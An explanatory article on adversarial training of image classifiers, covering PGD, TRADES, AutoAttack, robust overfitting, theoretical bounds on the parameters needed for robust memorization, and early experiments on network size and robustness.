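# Importance-Weighted Adversarial Training and the Model Capacity That Robust Classification Requires

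## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that labels images. An ordinary image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical to the human eye, because someone has shifted the pixel values in a carefully chosen direction. Adversarial training searches for such a copy of every training image and trains the network on it. This takes much more computation than ordinary training and needs larger networks.

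Importance-weighted variants of adversarial training address the need for large networks. They multiply each training example's loss by a weight that grows with the example's estimated importance, usually its closeness to the boundary between two classes. The aim is to focus a network's limited capacity (how complex a function it can represent) on the examples it is most likely to get wrong. Whether this appears to work depends partly on the attack used to measure robustness, since some defences withstand one common attack but fail under a stronger one.

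### Logits, cross-entropy and adversarial examples

For each input, a classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Suppose the three classes are cat, dog and frog, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. Here it is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a frog. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong. In this example, the margin is 1 for a cat and −2 for a frog.

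Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction as "cat" but raises the cat's probability to 0.99995 and lowers the loss to about 0.00005. Two classifiers can therefore make the same decision on every image and have very different losses, which causes problems for attacks that rely on the loss.

An image from CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most of this research, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which most papers rescale to between 0 and 1. The perturbation bound ε limits the change to each value separately. At ε = 8/255, about 3% of the range, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may change at once. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value, so the images within this bound form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original.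 An adversarial example for a correctly classified image is a valid image inside the ball that the model assigns to another class.

### Training on the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a minimization wrapped around a maximization:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

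Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image with label y from the data distribution 𝒟, δ for the perturbation, and L for the cross-entropy loss. The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). One step is

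$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

In the earlier example of a red value of 120, with ε = 8 and step size α = 2 on the 0–255 scale, the attack begins at a random point in the ball, say 125. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value. Suppose the gradient for this value is positive, so a redder pixel raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so the value moves by the full step to 127 whether the gradient is 0.0001 or 5, and would stay at 125 only if the gradient were exactly zero. If the next gradient is also positive, the value goes to 129, which is outside the ball, and the projection Π clips it back to 128.

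One training iteration starts with a batch of images, often 128 of them. The program runs PGD on each image with the network's weights held fixed; Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on CIFAR-10. It then computes the cross-entropy on the perturbed images, averages it over the batch and moves the weights one small step in the direction that lowers this average. The search starts over each time an image comes up again, because the network has changed. With seven attack steps and one weight update, an iteration needs about eight forward and backward passes, where ordinary training needs one. Standard adversarial training counts every image equally in the average, while importance-weighted methods let some images count more than others.

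Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, guarantees that updating the weights at the perturbed images lowers the worst-case loss when the functions are smooth and the maximizers are exact. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maximizers, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training.

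Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It replaces the single worst-case loss with the cross-entropy on the clean image plus a constant times a divergence between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images. Zhang and colleagues wrote that divergence as a cross-entropy, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Both forms compare the two outputs with each other and don't use the true label.

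### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a named attack, commonly PGD-20, which takes 20 steps. This measurement is an upper bound on the true value, the share of images with no adversarial example within the ball, because an attack may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Exact verification methods exist, but they do not scale to networks of the usual size.

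Mądry and colleagues had reason to think the gap was small. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, found that the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, and conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. However, this evidence covers only cross-entropy on networks they had trained themselves. It may not hold for networks trained differently, and a high cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong answer. With ten classes, an image whose true class gets probability 0.30, with the rest spread evenly, has a loss of 1.20 but is classified correctly, while an image whose true class gets 0.45 against 0.55 for one rival has a loss of only 0.80 but is misclassified.

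Scale is the more serious weakness. In terms of the logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0. Multiplying the logits of the cat example by 1,000 makes the other probabilities too small for the computer to represent, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD does not move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 model, where the gradient vanished in almost every coordinate. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD effective again. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, rescaled the logits of a TRADES model by factors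 from 0.001 to 1,000 and saw its accuracy under PGD change markedly. These are cases of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail because the model's gradients are misleading, even though adversarial examples exist.

PGD also has weaknesses as an optimizer. Its step size is fixed, and the result depends heavily on that size. The loss usually levels off after a few steps, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength.

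### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the evaluator no longer makes these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss is the closest of AutoAttack's four attacks to ordinary PGD. It starts with a large step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. It therefore searches the whole ball early on and later refines a promising point. AutoAttack runs it for 100 iterations.

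AutoAttack runs APGD again with a different objective, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Its basic, untargeted form is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat image with logits 2, 1 and 0 this gives −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. With logits 20, 10 and 0 it is again −0.5. Multiplying the logits by a constant leaves the loss unchanged, and the loss turns positive only when the prediction is wrong. The targeted version in AutoAttack puts the logit of one chosen wrong class in place of the largest other logit, with a slightly different denominator. It runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

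In a comparison on 43 models, changing the attack's loss lowered average robust accuracy more than changing its optimizer. With cross-entropy, the strongest fixed-step PGD attack left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Replacing PGD with APGD lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping PGD and switching to the untargeted DLR loss lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduced the Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. At each step, FAB approximates the decision boundary near the current point by a flat surface and projects the current point and the original image onto it. The next point is a mixture of the two projections. Once the class has changed, the attack moves back towards the original image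 and repeats the search from there, finding smaller and smaller perturbations. It has no step size to tune, and rescaling the logits does not affect its output.

The fourth component, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), uses only the model's class scores, so misleading gradients don't affect it. It starts from random vertical stripes of ±ε, then repeatedly picks a square patch at random and sets each of its colour channels to +ε or −ε, keeping the change if it shrinks the logit margin. The squares get smaller as the search goes on. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

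Such a mixture helps in two ways. When one attack fails badly on a model, the others can still succeed. Over the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein tested, the largest shortfall of a component against the best attack on the same model was 89 percentage points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square, 59 for FAB and under 12 for APGD with the targeted DLR loss. Attacks of similar strength can also succeed on different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 40 of a hundred and another breaks images 11 to 48, the measured robust accuracy is about 60% with either attack alone and 52% with both.

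AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robustness, and Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made it the standard on a public leaderboard. They also invited attacks designed against a particular defence, known as adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack shows signs of overestimating robustness.

The targeted runs are the stronger part of the APGD pair, but they take more computation. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (ESANN, April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried to match their strength with a single untargeted run. Variant A uses cross-entropy to initialize the attack and DLR for the main optimization. Variant A+ adds a few preliminary steps that push each image away from a low-ranked class, and variant B reverses the order of the losses in A. The table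 gives their results for two WideResNet-28-10 networks at ε = 8/255. A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: time | CIFAR-100: robust accuracy | CIFAR-100: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Variant B | 69.55% | 274 s | 43.01% | 215 s |
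| Variant A | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 215 s |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 s | 38.94% | 215 s |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

Variant A+ comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack on both datasets, in about a seventh of the time on CIFAR-10 and a sixth on CIFAR-100. Adding it to the targeted attack changes the result by only a few hundredths of a point, so it is mostly useful to people who don't have the compute to run the targeted attack. The cross-entropy attack came within about six points of the targeted one in all of the paper's comparisons, so they don't show how the faster variants would do on a model where cross-entropy falls short by tens of points.

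### Datasets, networks and checkpoints

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, so each test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes. SVHN, also used often, consists of photographs of house numbers.

Two network designs, ResNet-18 and WideResNet, recur. ResNet-18 has 18 layers, shortcut connections that skip over pairs of layers, and about 11 million parameters. A WideResNet has the same kind of shortcuts but many more channels per layer, and the two numbers in its name are its depth and widening factor. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters, WideResNet-34-10 has about 46 million, and WideResNet-70-16, the largest in common use, has roughly 267 million.

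Choosing how long to train is harder in adversarial training than in ordinary deep learning, where test error usually keeps falling, or at least does not rise, as training goes on. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) can rise during adversarial training while robust training loss keeps falling, which they named robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training. They also found robust overfitting on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with TRADES as well as plain adversarial training.

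Rice and colleagues trained WideResNets of many widths and found that the final robust error was clearly higher than the lowest robust error reached during training at every width. The lowest error still fell as the networks grew. They also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these alone did better than stopping training early.

Papers therefore often report two figures for one training run. The best checkpoint is the saved copy of the network with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the last checkpoint is the network at the end (Rice and colleagues averaged the final five epochs). Picking the best checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set, but researchers can avoid this by holding out some training images for the selection. With 1,000 images held out, Rice and colleagues got a robust test error of 46.9% from a ResNet-18,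 against 46.7% for the checkpoint that was best on the test set. The gap between the best and last checkpoints of a single run was much larger, at 8.2 points in their CIFAR-10 experiment, so a new method's best checkpoint can look much stronger than an old method's last one even if the two methods are equally good.

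## How many parameters it takes to fit data robustly: the theory

A trained network may fail to fit data robustly because it is too small or because training did not find good weights. Theorists leave training aside and ask how large a network must be for some choice of weights to correctly label every training image and every permitted perturbation of it.

### Capacity, memorization and the robustness ratio

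Two common measures of capacity are the parameter count, which is the number of weights and biases, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have some labelling that no line produces. For networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, the VC dimension is at most a constant times the square of the parameter count. A lower bound on the VC dimension therefore gives a lower bound on the number of parameters.

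A network memorizes N points if it gives each one its label. A family of networks that can do this for any labels has a VC dimension of at least N, so it needs at least about √N parameters. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2021 that about √N are also enough, up to logarithmic factors. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √N is about 224, but a network that small would be impractical. Even with one-dimensional inputs, 224 parameters would have to store 50,000 binary labels, which takes more than 200 bits per parameter, and weights in ordinary networks have 32 bits or fewer.

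Robust memorization requires the correct label at every training point and throughout a ball around it. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, described its difficulty with one number, the robustness ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{radius of the ball}}{\tfrac12 \times \text{smallest distance between differently labelled points}}$$

At ρ = 0 the problem is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1 the two closest balls of different classes touch, and no continuous function can give both labels at the point where they meet. Enlarging the dataset and the balls by the same factor doesn't change ρ, and it doesn't change the number of parameters needed because the network can rescale its first-layer weights.

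A line can separate two classes of points and still cut through the balls around them. Suppose two cats lie at (0, 0) and (20, 0) and a dog lies at (10, 2). The horizontal line at height 1 separates the dog from the cats. Each cat is 10.2 from the dog, so at ρ = 0.3 every ball has radius 1.53, and the line cuts through all three. No other straight line works, because a line with both cat balls on one side also has everything between them on that side, including the point (10, 1.5), which lies inside the dog's ball. The boundary has to bend around the dog, and a bend takes extra neurons. A straight line is enough only up to a radius of 1, which corresponds to ρ of just under 0.2.

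Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images of different classes. Dividing the perturbation bound by half this distance gives ρ.

| Dataset | Perturbation bound | Smallest distance between classes | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
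| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images: a duplicate that appears under more than one label and a very noisy example. Including the duplicate would make the smallest distance zero and robust memorization impossible. Since ρ depends only on the closest pair, it can make a dataset look harder than it is for most of its images.

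### Lower bounds

Gao, Cai and colleagues gave an early lower bound in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019). They showed that if a family of classifiers can robustly memorize any N well-separated points, with balls around the points that almost touch, its VC dimension is at least of the order of Nd, where d is the number of inputs. Ordinary memorization is possible with a VC dimension of the order of N log N. For ReLU networks of any depth, the robust bound means at least about √(Nd) parameters, or 12,400 for CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs. Li, Jin and colleagues also obtained √(Nd) in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning Is Difficult* (2022). Neither group stated how large ρ must be for the bound to hold. Kim and colleagues could prove it only for ρ of at least √(1 − 1/d), which is 0.9998 for CIFAR-10.

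For smaller ratios they proved a new bound. Some dataset of N points requires a parameter count P of at least a constant times

$$\big(\rho^2\min\{N,d\}+1\big)\,d \;+\; \min\Big\{\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}},\,\sqrt d\Big\}\sqrt N$$

The first term comes from the first hidden layer, which must have at least ρ²·min(N − 1, d) neurons. Each neuron has one weight for each of the d inputs, which gives the additional factor of d.

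The proof of the width bound uses a dataset in which the origin has one label and the d unit vectors (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on have the other. The smallest distance between the two classes is 1, so the balls have radius ρ/2. If the first layer has m neurons and m is less than d, its weight matrix has a null space of dimension at least d − m. Moving an input along any direction in the null space leaves every first-layer neuron's input unchanged, so every later layer also computes the same values.

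The network must distinguish every point in the ball around the origin from every point in the ball around a given unit vector. The differences between such pairs fill a ball of radius ρ around the unit vector. The null space must not enter that ball, so it has to be at least ρ away from each unit vector. The squared distances of the d unit vectors from a subspace of dimension d − m add up to exactly m, so at least one of them is m/d or less. This means that ρ² ≤ m/d, and so m ≥ ρ²d. For example, with three inputs and a single neuron with weights 1, 1 and −1, the null space is a plane 0.58 away from each unit vector. A single first-layer neuron can't robustly memorize this dataset above ρ = 0.58.

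The second term in the bound comes from the VC dimension. An example in four dimensions uses ρ = √(3/4), about 0.87, and the four coordinate unit vectors, each labelled positive or negative in any way. The positive data point has coordinate +1 for each positive vector and −1 for each negative one, and the negative data point has the opposite coordinates. The two data points are 4 apart, so the balls around them have radius 2ρ = √3. Each unit vector is exactly √3 from the data point that shares its label, so a network that robustly memorizes the two data points also gives the four unit vectors their chosen labels. This effect is strong only when ρ is close to 1. At ρ = 0.3 and N = 50,000, the second term is 234, compared with 224 for ordinary memorization.

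### Upper bounds

Kim and colleagues also constructed networks that robustly memorize any dataset, with a different formula for the number of parameters in each of three ranges of ρ. The table omits constants, logarithmic factors, and the d parameters needed to read the input. Its third column uses the values for CIFAR-10, N = 50,000 and d = 3,072.

| Range of ρ | Sufficient parameters | At the top of the range, for CIFAR-10's N and d |
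|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | 224, at ρ = 0.00000007 |
| up to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·ρ^(1/2), with a small error | 22,000, at ρ = 0.0036 |
| up to 1 | N·d²·ρ⁴ | 472 billion, near ρ = 1 |

When ρ is tiny, robustness requires no extra parameters. All three constructions first project the images from d coordinates onto a smaller number m. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between images to roughly √(m/d) times their original length, but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged, because a ball extends in every direction, including those the projection keeps. The projected balls stay apart as long as ρ is below about 0.4·√(m/d).

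For tiny ρ, around log N coordinates are enough. The network lays a grid over the projected space, numbers the cells, and uses the √N construction to memorize each number's label. Every ball lies inside a single cell, so the network gives all of its points the same label as its centre.

In the middle range, some balls cross from one cell into the next. A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot jump between cell numbers and makes mistakes in thin strips along the cell edges. Kim and colleagues can make these strips arbitrarily thin, and their guarantee allows errors on an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. The guarantee protects against random perturbations but not necessarily against adversarial ones, since an attacker may find even a very thin strip.

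For larger ρ, the projection has to keep about ρ²d coordinates. The network's width is then also about ρ²d, which matches the lower bound when N is greater than d.

### What the bounds say about networks for CIFAR-10

With N = 50,000, d = 3,072 and ρ = 0.3, the first layer needs at least 0.09 × 3,072 ≈ 276 neurons. Each neuron has 3,072 input weights, which gives a lower bound of about 0.85 million parameters. The upper bound is 50,000 × 3,072² × 0.0081, or about 3.8 billion. The upper bound is about 4,500 times larger because the lower bound includes little more than the first layer, while the construction behind the upper bound has roughly one layer of 276 × 276 weights for each image.

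ResNet-18, with 11 million parameters, and the largest WideResNet in common use, with 267 million, both lie between these figures, so the theory doesn't establish whether ResNet-18 is too small. The lower figure isn't a firm minimum for ResNet-18 because the formula assumes fully connected layers, where each neuron has its own weight for every input, whereas a convolutional network reuses a few weights across the image. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first layer has 64 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch in three colours. Its 1,728 weights produce 65,536 outputs, far more than 276.

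The ratio of 0.3 is measured in ℓ∞ distance, while the upper bound of 3.8 billion is for Euclidean (ℓ2) balls. The width bound ρ²·min(N − 1, d) holds for both. For ℓ∞ balls, Kim and colleagues proved a stronger bound: above ρ = 1/2, the first layer needs the full min(N − 1, d) neurons, or 3,072 for images of this size. CIFAR-10's ratio of about 0.3 is below that threshold, but SVHN's ratio of 0.66 is above it, and a fully connected first layer would need 9.4 million weights for the hardest dataset with that ratio.

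In *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) studied networks narrower than the input. They found that to keep the radius fixed as the dataset grows, the width must grow with the logarithm of N, but need not grow faster. At a fixed width k, the radius that works for every dataset shrinks roughly like N^(−2/k). The √N construction for ordinary memorization always has width 12, so it can't maintain a fixed radius for every dataset as N grows.

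For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this result is much weaker than the bound of 276 neurons. With ρ = 0.3, the necessary condition of Egosi and colleagues requires only a width above 2.2, because its constants are so large. Nobody has proved that logarithmic width is sufficient unless ρ is below roughly 1/√d, which is 0.018 here. They also showed that a width of d + 6, or 3,078 for CIFAR-10, is sufficient for every ρ below 1 if the network is deep enough.

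Other architectures can fit data robustly with fewer parameters than the ReLU construction. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) covers networks whose neurons compute the ℓ∞ distance between the input and a stored vector. According to the paper, two layers with a number of hidden neurons proportional to N are enough for perfect robustness on separated data. Such a network can act as a nearest-neighbour classifier, storing each training image and choosing the class of the closest one. If ρ is below 1, a perturbed image stays closer to its original than to any image of another class. Storing the CIFAR-10 training set takes 50,000 × 3,072 numbers, or about 154 million.

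### Smoothness and the law of Bubeck and Sellke

The figure of N·d parameters also appears in a well-known result about smooth functions. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input, so a small constant means a smooth function. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function f with P parameters that fits N noisy labels more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

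$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{Nd}{P}}$$

A Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore requires about N·d parameters, d times as many as an ordinary fit needs in this setting. Ignoring constant factors and using CIFAR-10's N and d, the smallest possible Lipschitz constant is 55 with 50,000 parameters, 3.7 with 11 million (the size of ResNet-18), and 1 with 154 million.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, the property that a smooth function takes nearly the same value at almost all points. Many high-dimensional distributions have this property, including Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres. If the N labels are random, +1 or −1, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits them all with probability at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A family with P parameters of reasonable size contains roughly exp(P) noticeably different functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so P must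 be at least about Nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the labels. Conversely, N(d + 1) parameters are enough for a smooth fit, because a function can store every point with its label and add a smooth bump around each point.

For robust memorization, Kim and colleagues require the right label inside the balls but do not limit how steeply the function changes between them. In their law, Bubeck and Sellke limit the steepness everywhere. Yang and colleagues proved that smoothness guarantees robustness when the class scores are far enough apart. If each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r near the image and the true class leads by at least 2, no perturbation of size r changes the prediction. But a robust function need not be smooth, since it can be flat inside two neighbouring balls and very steep in the gap between them. The results also apply to different data,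 since the law holds with high probability for random data with noisy labels, while the lower bounds on robust memorization concern the hardest dataset and need no noise.

The noise assumption is essential, because without it a small family might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly. It also means that a network can avoid the law if training stops before the network fits the noise. Bubeck and Sellke saw a connection between this and the benefit of early stopping that Rice and colleagues had found. Distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one, doesn't help unless the large network is exponentially large.

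The law is harder to apply to real images because photographs probably vary in far fewer ways than they have pixel values. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 100, N·d would drop from 154 million to 5 million, less than half the number of parameters in ResNet-18. Bubeck and Sellke tried a calculation of this kind for MNIST and called it "highly speculative". With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. These results match the prediction only loosely, and the experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, while the law is about training error and Euclidean smoothness.

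Without isoperimetry, the requirement can be much smaller. For arbitrary data in a bounded space, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of only √(N/P), with no factor of d. It also shows that no interpolating function, whatever its size, can have a Lipschitz constant below the order of N^(1/d). This bound matters only when N is exponentially large in d; for CIFAR-10, N^(1/d) is 1.004.

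*Does Order Matter* (2026) cites work by Das and colleagues that extends the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes common classification losses. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes the assumptions on the data distribution and extends the law to functions with several outputs and to samples that are not independent.

### Whether the volume of the ball uses up capacity

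Zhang, Zhu and colleagues gave a more intuitive argument for the capacity requirement in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), which introduced one of the weighting methods. They argued that fitting the whole neighbourhood around an image requires a great deal of capacity because the neighbourhood's volume grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

A larger ball doesn't by itself require more parameters. A classifier that labels every input "cat" needs one parameter and is correct throughout the ball around every cat, however large the ball. The bounds on robust memorization also grow much more slowly than volume. On CIFAR-10, doubling ρ from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the volume of each ball by 2^3072, but it raises the lower bound on parameters by a factor of 4 and the upper bound by a factor of 16. Since the upper bound holds for every dataset and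 is polynomial in d, the number of parameters required can't be exponential in d.

The number of parameters needed depends on the shape of the boundary. In the example with two cats and a dog, suppose the dog moves up from height 2 to height 20. At ρ = 0.3, the radius of the balls more than doubles, from 1.53 to 3.35, but the boundary can be simpler because a straight line now separates them easily. Dimension still matters, because with more inputs a perturbation can push an image towards another class in more directions, and a narrow first layer can't represent them all. The number of parameters this adds is of the order of d or d², and it depends on where the other classes lie.

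### From existence to trained networks

All the lower bounds on robust memorization apply to the hardest dataset with a given N, d and ρ. One such dataset, made up of the origin and the unit vectors, has little in common with photographs. If a wide, flat gap separated two classes of images, one neuron with 3,072 weights and a bias would be enough to classify all 50,000 images robustly. CIFAR-10 lies between these extremes, and nobody has proved a useful lower bound for it.

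The upper bounds do apply to CIFAR-10, but they only show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss if the network is wide enough, but the width they worked out for one case was exponential in d. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) reduced this to a polynomial for two-layer ReLU networks on well-separated data.

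The polynomial width can still be enormous because it depends on N divided by the target loss, raised to the power 1/γ, where γ measures the separation. For images scaled to length 1, γ is at most δ(δ − 2r), where δ is the smallest distance between any two images and r is the size of the perturbation. If δ is 0.3 and r is 0.05, γ is at most 0.06, so the power is at least about 17. The guarantee also covers only the attack used in training, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

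A network that fits the training images robustly may still do badly on new ones. The nearest-neighbour classifier is correct throughout the ball around every CIFAR-10 training image, but the training image closest to a new photograph often belongs to a different class. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are separated, and they attributed the weaker results of real networks to the training methods. In their experiments, adversarial training and TRADES both left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed the gap for TRADES. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) emphasizes the amount of training data, which none of the memorization bounds treat as a limit on generalization.

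## How much capacity adversarial training uses in practice

Since 2016, researchers have measured the effect of network size by adversarially training the same architecture at several sizes. The larger networks were usually more robust. This alone doesn't show that the smaller ones had too few parameters, because larger networks are also easier to optimize, and robust accuracy on new images also depends on the amount of training data.

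### Early experiments with larger networks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained versions of Inception v3, a convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. This varied the parameter count about sixteenfold, because the number of weights in a layer grows with its input channels times its output channels. At each size, they trained one network on clean images only and another with adversarial examples.

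The attack they trained against was much weaker than PGD. It took a single step, changing every pixel value by ε to push the network's prediction towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. They left half of the images in each batch clean. To measure robustness, they divided accuracy on attacked images by accuracy on clean ones, so a network that classifies 80% of clean images and 60% of attacked ones correctly scores 0.75.

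With adversarial training, this ratio rose steadily with network size and came close to 1 in the networks with twice the usual number of filters. Without it, medium-sized networks had the highest ratios. But the ratios came close to 1 only for one-step attacks. At ε = 8/255, adversarial training raised the standard network's accuracy against the one-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%. Against an iterative version of the same attack, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network. Larger networks also tended to do better against iterative attacks, but none came near a ratio of 1. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative attacks, got no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

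A year later, Mądry and colleagues made iterative training work on smaller datasets and also varied network size. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a fully connected layer of 64 units, for a total of about 13,000 parameters. They then repeatedly doubled the size of every layer, which roughly quadruples the parameters each time. The jump in robust accuracy at around 200,000 parameters came after two doublings. The perturbation bound was 0.3, which gives MNIST a robustness ratio of 0.81, much higher than CIFAR-10's 0.29 at the usual bound.

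The smallest networks learned accurate classifiers from clean images, but under PGD training they ended up predicting the same digit for every input. The loss function helps to explain this. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image has a cross-entropy of 2.30, and no attack can raise it. If another network classifies every clean image correctly, but the attack can always push the true digit's probability down to 0.05, its adversarial loss is 3.00. Adversarial training minimizes this loss, so it favors the first network even though that network is useless as a classifier.

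On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a ResNet with a version whose layers were ten times wider, giving it roughly a hundred times as many parameters. The wide network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under PGD-20. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the adversarial training loss fell as the networks grew. Mądry and colleagues concluded that robust classification needs significantly more capacity than ordinary classification.

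### Training error that stays above zero

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues motivated the weighting method in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* with a similar experiment. They trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Networks such as ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 can fit the clean training images completely, but here they hardly reached zero error on the adversarial training images. Large increases in the number of parameters lowered this error only by a small constant factor.

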